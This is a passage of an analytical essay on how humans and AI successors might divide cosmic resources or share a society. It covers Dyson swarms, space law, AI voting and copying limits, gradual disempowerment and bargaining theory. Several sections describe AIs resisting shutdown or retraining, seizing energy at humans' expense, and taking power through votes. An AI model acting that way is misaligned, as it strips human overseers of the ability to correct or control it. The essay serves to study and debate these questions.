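Armstrong and Sandberg work out what a launch would require. Their main design uses 30-gram replicators, machines that can build copies of themselves. Machines would take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power the mining, and the mined material becomes more collectors, which power faster mining. If each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit, dismantling Mercury takes just over 31 years. The finished swarm could then launch probes toward every reachable galaxy using at most six hours of the Sun's output.

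Successors could collect the six hours' worth of energy more slowly. A swarm with a hundredth of the capacity would need about a hundredth of the material and could collect the same energy in 25 days. Humanists could keep the solar system but grant successors a small mining concession on Mercury and a right to launch.

Launching heavier machines could require much more than a minor concession. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit for a replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, and launching machines that heavy could take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's entire output. Successors could instead send a few probes to a nearby star and build the main launcher there. If the star were ten light years away and the probes travelled at half the speed of light, this would delay the project by 20 years and put one part in 250 million of the reachable universe out of reach.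 That loss is about four times the Milky Way's share of the starlight, so successionists might give up more for a launch site here than for the whole galaxy.

A launch site may also be dangerous to its neighbours. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that one country or company could acquire enough resources within the solar system to become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. A Dyson swarm would be an extreme case. Humanists might therefore insist on running the launcher themselves, but successionists would then depend on them until the last probe had left.

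Under the Milky Way version, the successors would also need a right of passage. Armstrong and Sandberg think that dust inside the galaxy could make launching directly from the Sun impractical, and they suggest staging points roughly ten thousand light years outside the galaxy.

### A human enclave

If humans kept only the solar system, successors could settle every star around it. The Milky Way produces about 100 billion times as much power as the Sun, so the successors would have far more energy than the humans. If they built swarms of solar collectors around their stars, Earth's night sky would slowly go dark.

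Strength depends on intelligence as well as energy. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a superintelligence on Earth might defeat a less intelligent opponent that controlled a Dyson swarm. But the successors would probably have more energy and more intelligence, so the safety of the humanists' enclave would depend on whatever made the successors keep their word.

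If humans kept the whole Milky Way, the border would be much farther away, but the galaxy's edge is an awkward border because gravity binds the Milky Way to Andromeda and the smaller galaxies of the Local Group. Ord expects the two large galaxies to have merged within about 150 billion years, so if humans owned one and successors owned the other, their territories would eventually run into each other.

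The Local Group would make a better preserve. By about the same date, roughly 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will have carried every other group of galaxies permanently out of reach. After that, nobody outside the Local Group could invade it, even if they stopped respecting the treaty. Successionists would lose about as much by giving up the extra galaxies as they would from 14 years of delay. However, humans would still need protection from successors in neighbouring groups until the separation, a period more than ten times the present age of the universe.

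### Rules for distant galaxies

Some humanists would not mind what happened beyond their border. Panickssery's attachment to her own species gives her a reason to protect humans, but no obvious reason to want them in every galaxy. Someone who thinks a future without human values is nearly worthless would consider the successors' galaxies wasted, but not horrific. Almost any humanist would object if the successors filled those galaxies with suffering.

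Bentham's Bulldog accepts a limit of this kind, holding that common-sense morality is mostly about Earth and its surroundings, so long as nobody uses distant space in ways that are "too ghastly", such as building giant torture chambers. A successionist such as Faggella would give up little or nothing by accepting a ban on mass suffering, because he wants successors to experience bliss. Humanists might value the ban highly, which makes it a promising term for a trade.

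A rule against merely poor lives would be harder to agree on. Total utilitarianism implies what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Bentham's Bulldog admits that most people might be horrified if successors found that such a population was the best use of space. But banning it would forbid a future that some total utilitarians might want, so the two sides would do better to agree on a minimum standard that rules out only suffering.

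Successionists may want standards for the human region as well. Bentham's Bulldog fears that humans left in charge could spread factory farming across the galaxy or mistreat enormous numbers of digital minds, yet in the same essay offers humans "unfettered" control of the solar system. If a ban on mass suffering is worth having far away, it seems worth having in the human region too, but a humanist who cares about self-government would see outside supervision as a real drawback.

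Most of the distant region would be impossible to inspect. An inspector travelling at the speed of light could go only halfway to the edge of the reachable universe and still return or send a message home. Ord estimates that this smaller sphere contains about 2 billion galaxies, so settlers in roughly nine in ten reachable galaxies could never report to Earth.

*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) describes the same barrier for a civilisation that spreads at a steady speed. Colonies beyond a certain radius are founded too late for any message to reach home. The geometry implies that if the settlers travel at the speed of light, colonies in only an eighth of the final volume can reply. At half that speed the share rises to about 30 per cent, because slower settlers never reach the most distant galaxies.

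Minimum standards would therefore have to be part of the settlers' own values and institutions before they left. Even then, the standards might not last. Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift over billions of years until something very different had replaced it. Humanists could check the design of the first probes, but if they later discovered a mistake, they could not correct it in the distant galaxies.

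### If humans later want more

A territory that looks vast today could become too small if human energy use kept growing. Vinding's *The future of growth* cites calculations by the physicist Tom Murphy that, at 2.3 per cent annual growth, people would need the Sun's entire output within 1,350 years and that of every star in the Milky Way within 2,500. Owning the whole galaxy instead of one star would therefore meet demand for only another 1,150 years. In practice, growth would have to slow sooner, because the Milky Way is 100,000 light years across and nobody could cross it in time.

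*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) finds a similar limit for population. If settlers had to expand the volume of space they occupied by 2 per cent a year, their frontier would have to reach the speed of light sometime between 2900 and 3400. Lower growth rates could delay this for about 10,000 years, and a stable population would never reach the limit.

No fixed territory can satisfy demand that keeps growing exponentially, so the bargain depends on humans eventually having as much as they want. Bostrom's preference for one certain galaxy over a small chance of a hundred suggests that they might. But people's preferences could change once they owned a galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very wealthy people may turn to whichever desires are hardest to satisfy. Careful reflection could also lead more people to linear values, on which doubling the resources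 doubles the value.

Humanists could guard against this by reserving the Local Group now, even if they expected to need only the solar system. Getting it later would be much harder, since successors might already live there. The reserve would be a small loss for successionists who wanted the largest possible total, but not for any who wanted to settle nearby stars first.

### Dividing time, energy or types of world

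The two camps could also share the same region by using it at different times. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase information is lower at lower temperatures. Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years the radiation that fills space could be a trillionth as warm as it is today. If temperature were the only constraint, the same energy would then support a trillion times as much computation. Successors whose minds ran on computers might therefore prefer to claim their galaxies early but wait to use them.

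Humans want warm planets and shining stars, so they could have a galaxy first and leave it to the AI successors once its stars burn out. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into starlight over their lifetimes, so the successors would inherit nearly all of that mass. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. In principle, the successors could get over 50 times as much energy from the dead stars as humans had received while the stars were shining.

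This could make far more of a galaxy available to both sides than cutting it in half. But successors would have to wait hundreds of billions of years, perhaps trillions, while humans control what the successors were promised. Ord adds that other researchers dispute the benefits of waiting, and that it may be impossible to build reliable computers for such low temperatures. Successionists who care about how soon good lives begin would dislike the plan anyway.

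A division by energy could start much sooner. Earth receives about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. Successors could collect most of the rest, leaving a gap for the light that reaches Earth. Humans would keep the daylight they have now, and successors would not need to leave the solar system. But humans would live inside a machine that could cut off their sunlight, and the two sides would live so close together that they would need common rules for much more than energy.

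MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some groups may want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their stars, while others want different natural resources. Humans could take the Earthlike planets in many systems, and successors could take the asteroids, gas giants and dead stars. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* assumes about one sufficiently Earthlike world for every five stars. Successors would give up very little by reserving those planets and the sunlight that falls on them for humans, but reserving the stars as well could mean giving up a fifth of all stars. Spreading out would protect humanity against a disaster in any one place, but each human planet would still be an enclave with a border to defend.

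Once the successors have left, the near and far division requires less from the two sides than the other plans do. They don't have to share a power supply or take turns, and the distance between them grows as space expands.

### What space law leaves open

Nobody can currently sell or give away the territory in any of these plans. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, all of space, including every moon and planet, is "not subject to national appropriation", whether by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation. A treaty that made the solar system human property and gave the other stars to AI successors would therefore conflict with existing law.

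The ban on claiming territory in space does not settle who owns material extracted there. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own resources they extract in space, and the United States maintains that extraction is not in itself appropriation. An article in The Guardian describes Russia and China as defending space as common property against "western-style celestial land grabs". It also mentions proposals for a consent-based system, like Antarctica's, that would let people extract what they needed to survive, such as water.

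Dismantling Mercury would be an extreme test of this distinction. A company could claim to own only the material it had mined, but after 31 years there would be no planet left for anyone else. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes an international understanding of the treaty that would deal with such de facto grabs. It argues that the question matters enormously because almost all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system.

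The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty wrote it for governments, and made them responsible for what their companies and citizens do in space. An independent AI civilisation would be neither a government nor a citizen. The treaty also calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". Humanists could cite that phrase in their favour, but the treaty doesn't specify whether humanity may transfer this province to others. Any government can withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

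Countries could begin with a temporary agreement. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim terms. Talks on a permanent agreement started after five years, and the agreement took effect four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States. An interim agreement on deep space would have to restrict launches, because nobody could call back probes travelling at nearly the speed of light. If replacing that agreement also took nine years, successionists would lose about 27 galaxies out of 20 billion.

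## Could humans and AI successors share one society?

Humans and AIs could live under the same laws, trade in the same markets and perhaps vote in the same elections. Proposals for such a society differ mainly in how much power AIs would have. Some include only property and contract rights, while others add the vote, which could put AIs in charge within a generation.

### Contracts without votes

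In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights in order to protect humans. They start from present law, under which an AI is its maker's property. If a company finds that a highly capable AI has goals of its own, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will have reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by striking first, whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off at peace.

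An ordinary sale has the same structure if no court will enforce it. In their example, buyer and seller each get 1 point if nothing changes hands and 3 points if both keep their word. If only one keeps it, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Cheating scores higher whatever the other does, so no sale takes place. If a court orders damages when one side cheats, both end up with 2, and keeping the deal becomes the better choice.

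Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations already can. A single contract not to fight would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But people and AIs could make billions of small deals, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine, until the future trade they expected was worth more than anything they could seize today. Giving AIs only a right not to be switched off would do less for peace. It would produce nothing new to share, and humans who expected AIs to grow stronger would be tempted to withdraw it while they could.

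This peace depends on humans having something to sell. They might, even if AIs become better at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour will still pay an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in billings. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which people also need to stay alive, would do better to take the power stations and let humans starve. A successor civilisation with linear values could always use more energy, so trade in labour looks like a weak protection against the successors that many successionists hope for.

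The proposal also gives successionists rather little, because AIs would be protected as traders but would hardly succeed humans. It advises against giving AIs a right to improve themselves, reproduce or have full privacy, since any of these could let them become much stronger than humans without warning. It takes no firm position on whether AIs should vote. Foreign companies and resident non-citizens often can't vote, but governments seldom tax them into ruin, because their business is valuable. AIs could hold property on the same basis.

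### The case for giving AIs more

There is a moral case for going further. People let children grow up to be free and sometimes powerful. If an AI had an equally sophisticated mind, running on silicon would be a poor reason to refuse it the same freedom. Most of us would be appalled by parents who genetically engineered a daughter to have no aim except to serve them, and who had her brain altered whenever she took up a hobby. Yet many people want something close to this from an AI.

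Supporters of this view distinguish a violent loss of human power from a peaceful one. In the peaceful version, humans end up with a small share of wealth and influence but keep their rights and become richer, as many landowning aristocrats did during the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Industrial workers improved their position by earning wages, while an AI that anyone can copy may earn barely enough to pay for its own electricity. The old and new elites could also merge through marriage, which humans and AIs could not do.

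Bentham's Bulldog would carry out a handoff to AIs by giving them political as well as economic rights. Digital minds could be so numerous that equal rights would eventually leave them making nearly all decisions. Power would pass to them without an overthrow, as it does from one human generation to the next. Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that this disenfranchises humans by arguing that keeping power from a far larger number of digital minds would disenfranchise many more. This argument should carry weight with anyone who thinks such minds matter, but it treats their number as a given, when somebody would decide how many to make.

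### How quickly humans would be outvoted

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why ordinary democratic principles stop working in a society shared by humans and AIs. Software can copy itself as fast as someone can build the hardware to run it, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime.

Suppose there are always 8 billion human voters and at first 8 million AI voters, or one for every thousand humans. If the number of AIs grows at a yearly rate *g*, the human share of the vote after *t* years is 1 / (1 + 0.001 × (1 + *g*)^*t*).

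| Growth in the number of AI voters | Humans lose their majority after | Humans have 1 per cent of votes after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 349 years | 581 years |
| 10 per cent a year | 72 years | 121 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 17 years |
| Doubling every month | 10 months | 17 months |

Starting with fewer AIs hardly helps. If there were only 8,000 at first, yearly doubling would give them a majority after 20 years instead of ten.

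Copying also threatens elections in a way that a high human birth rate doesn't. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, points out that parents have little control over their children's politics, whereas the maker of an AI can tune its preferences. Whoever could afford the most computing power could then create the most votes. AIs would have as much reason as humans to fear this, since one AI could make enough copies of itself to outvote all the others.

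Public money would run out in much the same way. Paying 8 billion people $20,000 a year costs $160 trillion. After 20 years of yearly doubling there would be about 8.4 trillion AIs, and the same sum shared equally would come to $19 each. Tax revenue would probably grow too, but a population that keeps growing until its members earn only enough to cover their running costs would absorb any increase. Sharing by need would be even worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that the money needed to keep one person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

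Humans could lose their economic influence more slowly, without anyone taking anything from them. Suppose they own 99 per cent of all wealth, and that their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while AI-owned wealth grows by 15 per cent. Humans would own half of the total after about 50 years and 1 per cent after about 101 years. This could happen even if both sides earned 15 per cent on their investments, if humans spent ten points of it on living well. Humans would by then be 138 times as rich as when they started, which would please a humanist who wanted safety and comfort but not one who wanted humans to steer the future.

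### Limits on copying, and votes that don't multiply

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether special rules for AIs would be a new form of racial supremacy. They test this by asking whether people would accept the same rules for humans with the same abilities. If anyone could use a machine to turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit its use. They might require parents to get a permit or put down a bond large enough to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves as adults, electoral law might make them share one vote with their duplicates.

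A bond protects the welfare budget, but a rich AI could still pay for a billion copies and gain a billion votes. Making copies share a vote prevents this but doesn't protect the budget. Quotas would solve both problems, but successionists would lose more under quotas than under the other rules, since many of them want as many flourishing minds as possible.

Goldstein and Salib suggest several other rules. Electoral law could exclude AIs that only carry out one person's wishes, because their votes would duplicate that person's. It could also cap the AIs' combined share of the vote and require random variation in the political outlook of new AIs, so that nobody could mass-produce supporters.

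Capping AIs' share of the vote, or making copies share one vote, would leave successors free to multiply but make votes extremely unequal. With 8.4 trillion AIs and a cap of one third, one human vote would count as much as the votes of about 2,100 AIs. If the original 8 million AIs had to share their votes with their copies, one human vote would count as much as those of about a million AIs. Democracies do tolerate some inequality of this kind. California has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming, but each state has two US senators. It is harder to imagine trillions of capable minds accepting a ratio of a million to one forever, or to justify it to them.

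### Vetoes, constitutions and endowments

With reserved seats, no one has to decide how much each vote should count. Humans could elect one chamber of a legislature and AIs the other, with each chamber able to veto any law.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that a human veto over wiser AIs would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The analogy works only if humans and AIs have the same goal. If AIs wanted to use Earth for something other than people, their superior planning would make a veto more valuable to humans. The objection is stronger against a general veto, which could stop AIs from protecting wild animals or other digital minds whenever voters weren't interested. A narrower veto, covering human lives, human property and the places where humans live, would protect most of what humanists care about, and successionists would lose little.

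Most constitutions let a large majority amend them, and once AIs cast 99.9 per cent of the votes, they could meet any such threshold by themselves. To protect humans, a constitution would have to require a separate majority of humans for any amendment that affected them. The essay by Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that an early handoff should be reversible through a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, and humans would have to be able to start that process without AI votes.

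Another difficulty is that digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that if wars, revolutions and confiscations happened as often as they have historically, but on digital timescales, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them. At a thousand times human speed, an 80-year life would span 80,000 years of AI politics. If a constitution lasted 240 of those years, about as long as the American one has, three months would pass for humans.

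Endowments would give humans their own resources, so they wouldn't depend on wages or on each year's budget. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that present-day humanity should control a sizeable fraction of all accessible resources, such as 10 per cent. As a less demanding minimum, they suggest one quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person. By Ord's estimate of the starlight within reach, each share would include the light of about 100,000 Suns.

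How the endowment is defined matters as much as its size. A fixed stock of wealth would shrink as a share of total wealth whenever AI wealth grew faster. A permanent claim on 10 per cent of all income would avoid this, but somebody would have to keep collecting and paying it, and an AI electorate might prefer to stop.

All these remedies therefore need defenders after humans have become a small minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and that design their own successors to want the same. They compare this to how societies look after the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family at some expense. But they are uneasy about engineering minds to consent, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be loyal. For a successionist who wants successors to discover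 values beyond human imagination, a built-in duty to protect humans would be a real limit, though perhaps a bearable one.

### Losing influence without a broken promise

Even if AIs honoured every rule, humans might still lose their influence over society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they cannot work without people. About 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can stop cooperating if treated badly enough. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, which limits how destructive they can be and still survive.

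If AIs replace people in all these roles, humans could lose control without anyone plotting against them. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions lose business to those that don't, and governments that keep human officials and soldiers fall behind their rivals. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AIs to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. A government with automated police no longer has to worry that its officers will refuse an order.

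Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people are prosperous but no longer influence where society is going, like the humans in the earlier calculation who were 138 times richer and owned 1 per cent. Under absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to live. Redistribution would delay poverty, but people who had supported themselves by working would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. The paper compares this to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and so can give less attention to their citizens.

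This is a serious problem for any bargain over a shared society. A treaty could guarantee humans their votes, seats and property, but even if everyone obeyed it, those rights could matter less every year. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AIs make. A treaty could use such measures to trigger new talks, but humans might have little left to bargain with by the time the figures looked alarming.

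In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib reply that this kind of forecast underrates markets and democracy. They compare it to Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. Marx correctly identified forces that pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but he did not foresee the welfare state. They argue that voters don't want to starve, so if AI takes most jobs, they will vote to tax its profits. People who receive that money will remain customers, and companies will keep making what those customers want.

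They also think the rentier comparison is wrong. It draws on the economist Hazem Beblawi, who was describing states that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it, such as those in the Gulf. Taxes on AIs that citizens own would be different, because the government would need the owners to keep producing and paying. Norway has great oil wealth, and its government still answers to voters. Even if a single company owned every AI, a majority could vote to tax it heavily or take it over.

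These are good replies for a society in which humans own the AIs and cast the votes. They show that human influence needn't end when human labour loses value, though the gradual disempowerment argument sometimes makes that outcome sound almost automatic. They are less reassuring about force, since owners can threaten to stop production only if the state cannot seize the machines and run them without the owners' help.

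The replies mostly fail once AIs own themselves and vote, which is what a successionist would be bargaining for. The government would then depend on AI taxpayers, and politicians would need AI support to win. An AI majority could vote to tax rich humans, just as ordinary people can vote to tax a rich AI company. Goldstein and Salib propose their voting rules because they recognise that copying could break democracy, so their case for liberal institutions includes not giving every copy an equal vote.

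### Would uploaded humans satisfy both sides?

If humans could become digital, the two groups might merge. Bostrom and Shulman think a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that the person could survive as the emulation, much as people survive a coma. Uploaded people could think faster, enhance their minds and live wherever computers can run. They would also want minimum protections for digital minds, because they would need those protections themselves. Some successionists might welcome uploaded people as heirs, and some humanists would see them as humanity continuing in a new form.

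People who want to transform themselves, as Peter Thiel does, might prefer this to either side's original plan. It could also suit Panickssery, as long as each generation endorsed the next.

Strict humanists would refuse to upload. Some doubt that an upload is the same person, or conscious at all, and if they are right, uploading everyone would amount to human extinction. Hoel wants there to be humans forever, and human minds running on servers probably wouldn't satisfy him. People who stayed biological would face the same problem with uploads as with AIs, because uploads can copy themselves just as easily. One ambitious person with enough hardware could outvote everyone else, so uploads would need the same limits on copying and voting as AIs.

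Strict successionists also have reasons to reject uploading. Shiller expects that repairing human nature would be harder than starting afresh. Shulman and Bostrom add that changing a human mind enough to make it very happy might take a lot of resources, and might destroy the identity that uploading was meant to preserve. Much of the brain also handles tasks such as detailed vision, which seem to add little to how aware a person is. For someone who wants the most well-being from each unit of energy, an uploaded human is an inefficient design. Uploading is therefore best seen as an option for individuals who want it, and any agreement between the two sides should include a place for them.

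### Living together or apart

A shared society suits humanists who want a say in the whole future, which they would give up by retreating to one star or galaxy. It also suits anyone in either camp who wants to prevent suffering everywhere, because inspectors can visit a computer on Earth or Mars, but most distant settlements could never send a report home. Successionists could protect digital minds that humans own, instead of leaving them to a human government with full control of its territory.

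The two sides could also keep trading. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that parties with linear values would gain much from trade once they have divided the universe. Goldstein and Salib answer that such parties can still specialise and invent. If one side developed better engines and the other better computers, trading them could let both sides reach more galaxies before the expansion of space put those galaxies out of range. Neighbours can keep exchanging such discoveries long after distant settlers have lost contact.

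Separation suits humanists who want to govern themselves. In their own territory, humans could have one vote each without being outvoted by AIs, and they would not need a constitution that gave one person more weight than a million other minds. Successors would gain just as much, because they could multiply, improve themselves and keep their affairs private, the freedoms a shared society would have most reason to restrict. Neither side would have to persuade the other to respect its rights each time a new parliament was formed.

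Goldstein and Salib imagine something in between, a federation in which planets largely govern themselves and the common rules become weaker as they cover more territory. But any separation has to begin with a period of living together, because the successors will come into existence on Earth and need the solar system's resources before they can leave. If that period lasted about three decades, which is how long it might take to dismantle Mercury, a population of 8 million AIs that doubled every year would grow to more than 8 quadrillion. The two sides would therefore have to agree on rules for copying and voting before the first launch, even if they planned never to share a government afterward.

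## How large a share would each side get?

Many divisions could leave both camps better off than fighting, so they would still have to choose one. Ord leaves that choice to bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how people divide the gains from an agreement.

A simple example shows how much room there is for argument. Let *x* be the humanists' share of the resources within reach. Humanists have satiable values and score a division at *x* / (*x* + 0.001). The score is 0 if they get nothing, 0.5 if they get a thousandth of the resources, 0.91 if they get a hundredth and 0.999 if they get everything. Successionists have linear values and score the same division at 1 − *x*. The 0.001 is illustrative, since nobody knows how much would satisfy humanists.

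Suppose that without a deal the two camps fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes everything. Each side's expected payoff without a deal is then about 0.5. Humanists gain from any deal that gives them more than a thousandth, and successionists gain from any deal that gives humanists less than half. Within that range, a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other.

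### The Nash solution

The standard answer, from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), is to multiply the two sides' surpluses and choose the deal with the largest product. This favours deals in which both sides gain substantially. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) compares a deal that gives two bargainers surpluses of 4 and 4 with one that gives them 2 and 6. Both add up to 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so the rule selects the even deal.

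Nash did not simply assume the product. He started from conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution ought to meet:

- Pareto optimality: neither side could gain more at no cost to the other.
- Symmetry: if the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: the deal stays the same if one side scores everything out of 100 instead of out of 1.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: ruling out deals that the two sides would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

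Only the product rule meets all four axioms. To prove this, we can rescale the scores so that the deal with the largest product gives each side a surplus of 1. No possible deal can now have surpluses that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that nearly always picked the original deal and occasionally picked this other deal would have a product above 1. We then enlarge the set of deals to include every pair of surpluses that adds up to 2 or less. This larger set is the same from both sides, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select a surplus of 1 each. By the last axiom, the answer stays the same when we remove the added deals.

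Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) also derives a solution from a model of the negotiation itself. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, by the economist Özgür Kıbrıs (2008), describes a later model in which two people take turns making offers until one accepts. The more patient they both are, the closer their agreement comes to the Nash solution. Successionists who lose only one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe per year of delay can be very patient.

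### Working out the division

With even odds, the humanists' surplus is *x* / (*x* + 0.001) − 0.5, and the successionists' surplus is (1 − *x*) − 0.5, or 0.5 − *x*. The table shows the product of the two surpluses for several values of *x*.

| Humanists' share | Humanists' surplus | Successionists' surplus | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0 | 0.499 | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 0.409 | 0.490 | 0.200 |
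| 3.1 per cent | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.220 |
| 10 per cent | 0.490 | 0.400 | 0.196 |
| 50 per cent | 0.498 | 0 | 0 |

To find the peak exactly, look for the share at which a tiny extra slice would raise the humanists' surplus by the same proportion as it lowered the successionists'. That condition is

0.001 / (*x* + 0.001)² ÷ [*x* / (*x* + 0.001) − 0.5] = 1 / (0.5 − *x*),

which simplifies, very nearly, to *x*² + 0.002*x* = 0.001. The positive solution is *x* ≈ 0.031. Humanists then score 0.031 / 0.032, or about 0.97, and successionists score 1 − 0.031, also about 0.97. Both sides get nearly everything they could have won, without the even chance of losing it all.

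The humanists' share is small, but it is about 30 times the amount that would half satisfy them. The multiple can be much larger. Suppose the Milky Way, with about a billionth of the reachable starlight, would half satisfy humanists. At even odds, they would gain nothing by accepting the Milky Way alone, because they already expect half satisfaction from fighting. Their Nash share would be about one part in 32,000 of the reachable starlight, or the light of some 32,000 Milky Ways, and successionists would hardly notice the difference between giving up that much and giving up the Milky Way alone.

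### What power does to the shares

Now suppose successionists would win nine times in ten. The defaults become about 0.1 for humanists and 0.9 for successionists, so the product to maximise is [*x* / (*x* + 0.001) − 0.1] × (0.1 − *x*). The same steps as before lead to a convenient approximation for any odds:

*x* ≈ √(0.001 × humanists' chance of winning ÷ successionists' chance) − 0.001.

With odds of one to nine, the square root is about 0.0105, and the humanists' share is about 0.010.

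| Humanists' chance of winning | Humanists' share | Humanists' score | Successionists' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 per cent | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 per cent | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 2 | 3.1 per cent | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 9 in 10 | 9 per cent | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Because the humanists' share depends on the square root of their odds, odds nine times worse cut it to about a third of what it was. Their score falls much less, from 0.97 to 0.91, because even a 1 per cent share is ten times what would half satisfy them. The weaker side also gains more from a deal. When the humanists have a one-in-ten chance of winning, a deal raises their score by 0.81 over their default and the successionists' by only 0.09.

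Each side's share depends on bargaining skill as well as military strength. Nash assumed that the two bargainers were equally skilled and knew each other's tastes completely, and neither would be likely if a superintelligence negotiated for one side. Kıbrıs explains that economists allow for unequal skill by raising each surplus to a power before multiplying, with a larger exponent for the stronger bargainer. If the odds of winning a fight are even but successionists have nine times the humanists' bargaining weight, humanists again get about 1 per cent of the territory, as they can when they have a large disadvantage in war.

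Power matters much more to humanists with linear values. Suppose both sides are linear and evenly matched, and fighting would destroy nothing. Each expects half the resources from a fight, so no division can leave both better off. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side's default (what it expects without a deal) falls to 40 per cent. The Nash solution then divides everything equally, and each side gains 10 percentage points, half of what the war would have destroyed. If successionists would win that war nine times in ten, the defaults are 8 per cent for humanists and 72 per cent for successionists. Splitting the avoided loss equally leaves humanists with 18 per cent and successionists with 82 per cent.

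Effective Altruism Forum user tylermjohn expects to gain little from trade because he wants stars, and a star that goes to him cannot also go to somebody else. He thinks he might do better by paying the owners of digital minds to make those minds very happy, which would cost the owners relatively little.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

Some people think that alternatives nobody would have chosen can still be relevant. If one side could have gained a lot, perhaps it should get more than a side that could never have gained much. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a rule that takes these possible gains into account. Each side gets the same fraction of the largest surplus it could get without pushing the other below its default, and that fraction is made as large as possible.

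At even odds, humanists could get at most half the resources before successionists preferred to fight, which would give humanists a surplus of 0.498. Successionists could get at most 99.9 per cent, for a surplus of 0.499. A humanist share of 3.1 per cent gives each side about 94 per cent of its maximum surplus, so the two rules agree. They agree at every set of odds in this example because the possible deals look the same from both sides once the scores are rescaled. Both rules satisfy symmetry, scale invariance and Pareto optimality, and when the deals are symmetric in this way, those three axioms determine the answer.

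The rules give different results when the possible deals are less symmetrical. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a country that wants to join it bargaining over the tariff, *t*, that the country may charge on European goods. The Union scores the result at 1 − *t*, the country scores it at √*t*, and both score 0 if the talks fail. The Nash solution is a tariff of one third, which gives the Union 0.67 and the country 0.58. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a tariff of 0.38, which gives each of them 0.62. Humanists who scored deals the way the country does would therefore prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

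Humanists would not always prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Suppose an existing law ruled out any deal that gave humans more than a tenth of the resources. In the main example, the Nash share would remain 3.1 per cent, because the two sides would not have chosen such a deal anyway. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the law would lower the most humanists could get, and their share would fall to 2.7 per cent. These differences are small compared with the effect of power, which moved the share from 0.2 to 9 per cent in the table.

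### Stable without being fair

Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining rule can be read either as a prediction of what rational negotiators will agree to or as advice to an arbitrator who wants a good compromise. Nash meant his solution as a prediction. A prediction should depend on power, because no one will accept less than they could expect by refusing. That dependence is hard to defend in advice to an arbitrator, because it implies that a camp would deserve a larger share for building a larger army or seizing most of the world's computing power.

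An arbitrator might want to equalise the two sides' gains or to maximise their total. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves that the product rule is a compromise between these aims, and that it leans toward maximising the total. Neither aim corrects for an unjust starting point, because what each side would get without a deal could still depend on force. Humanists who believe that people have a right to live will object to giving up even a little territory in exchange for that right.

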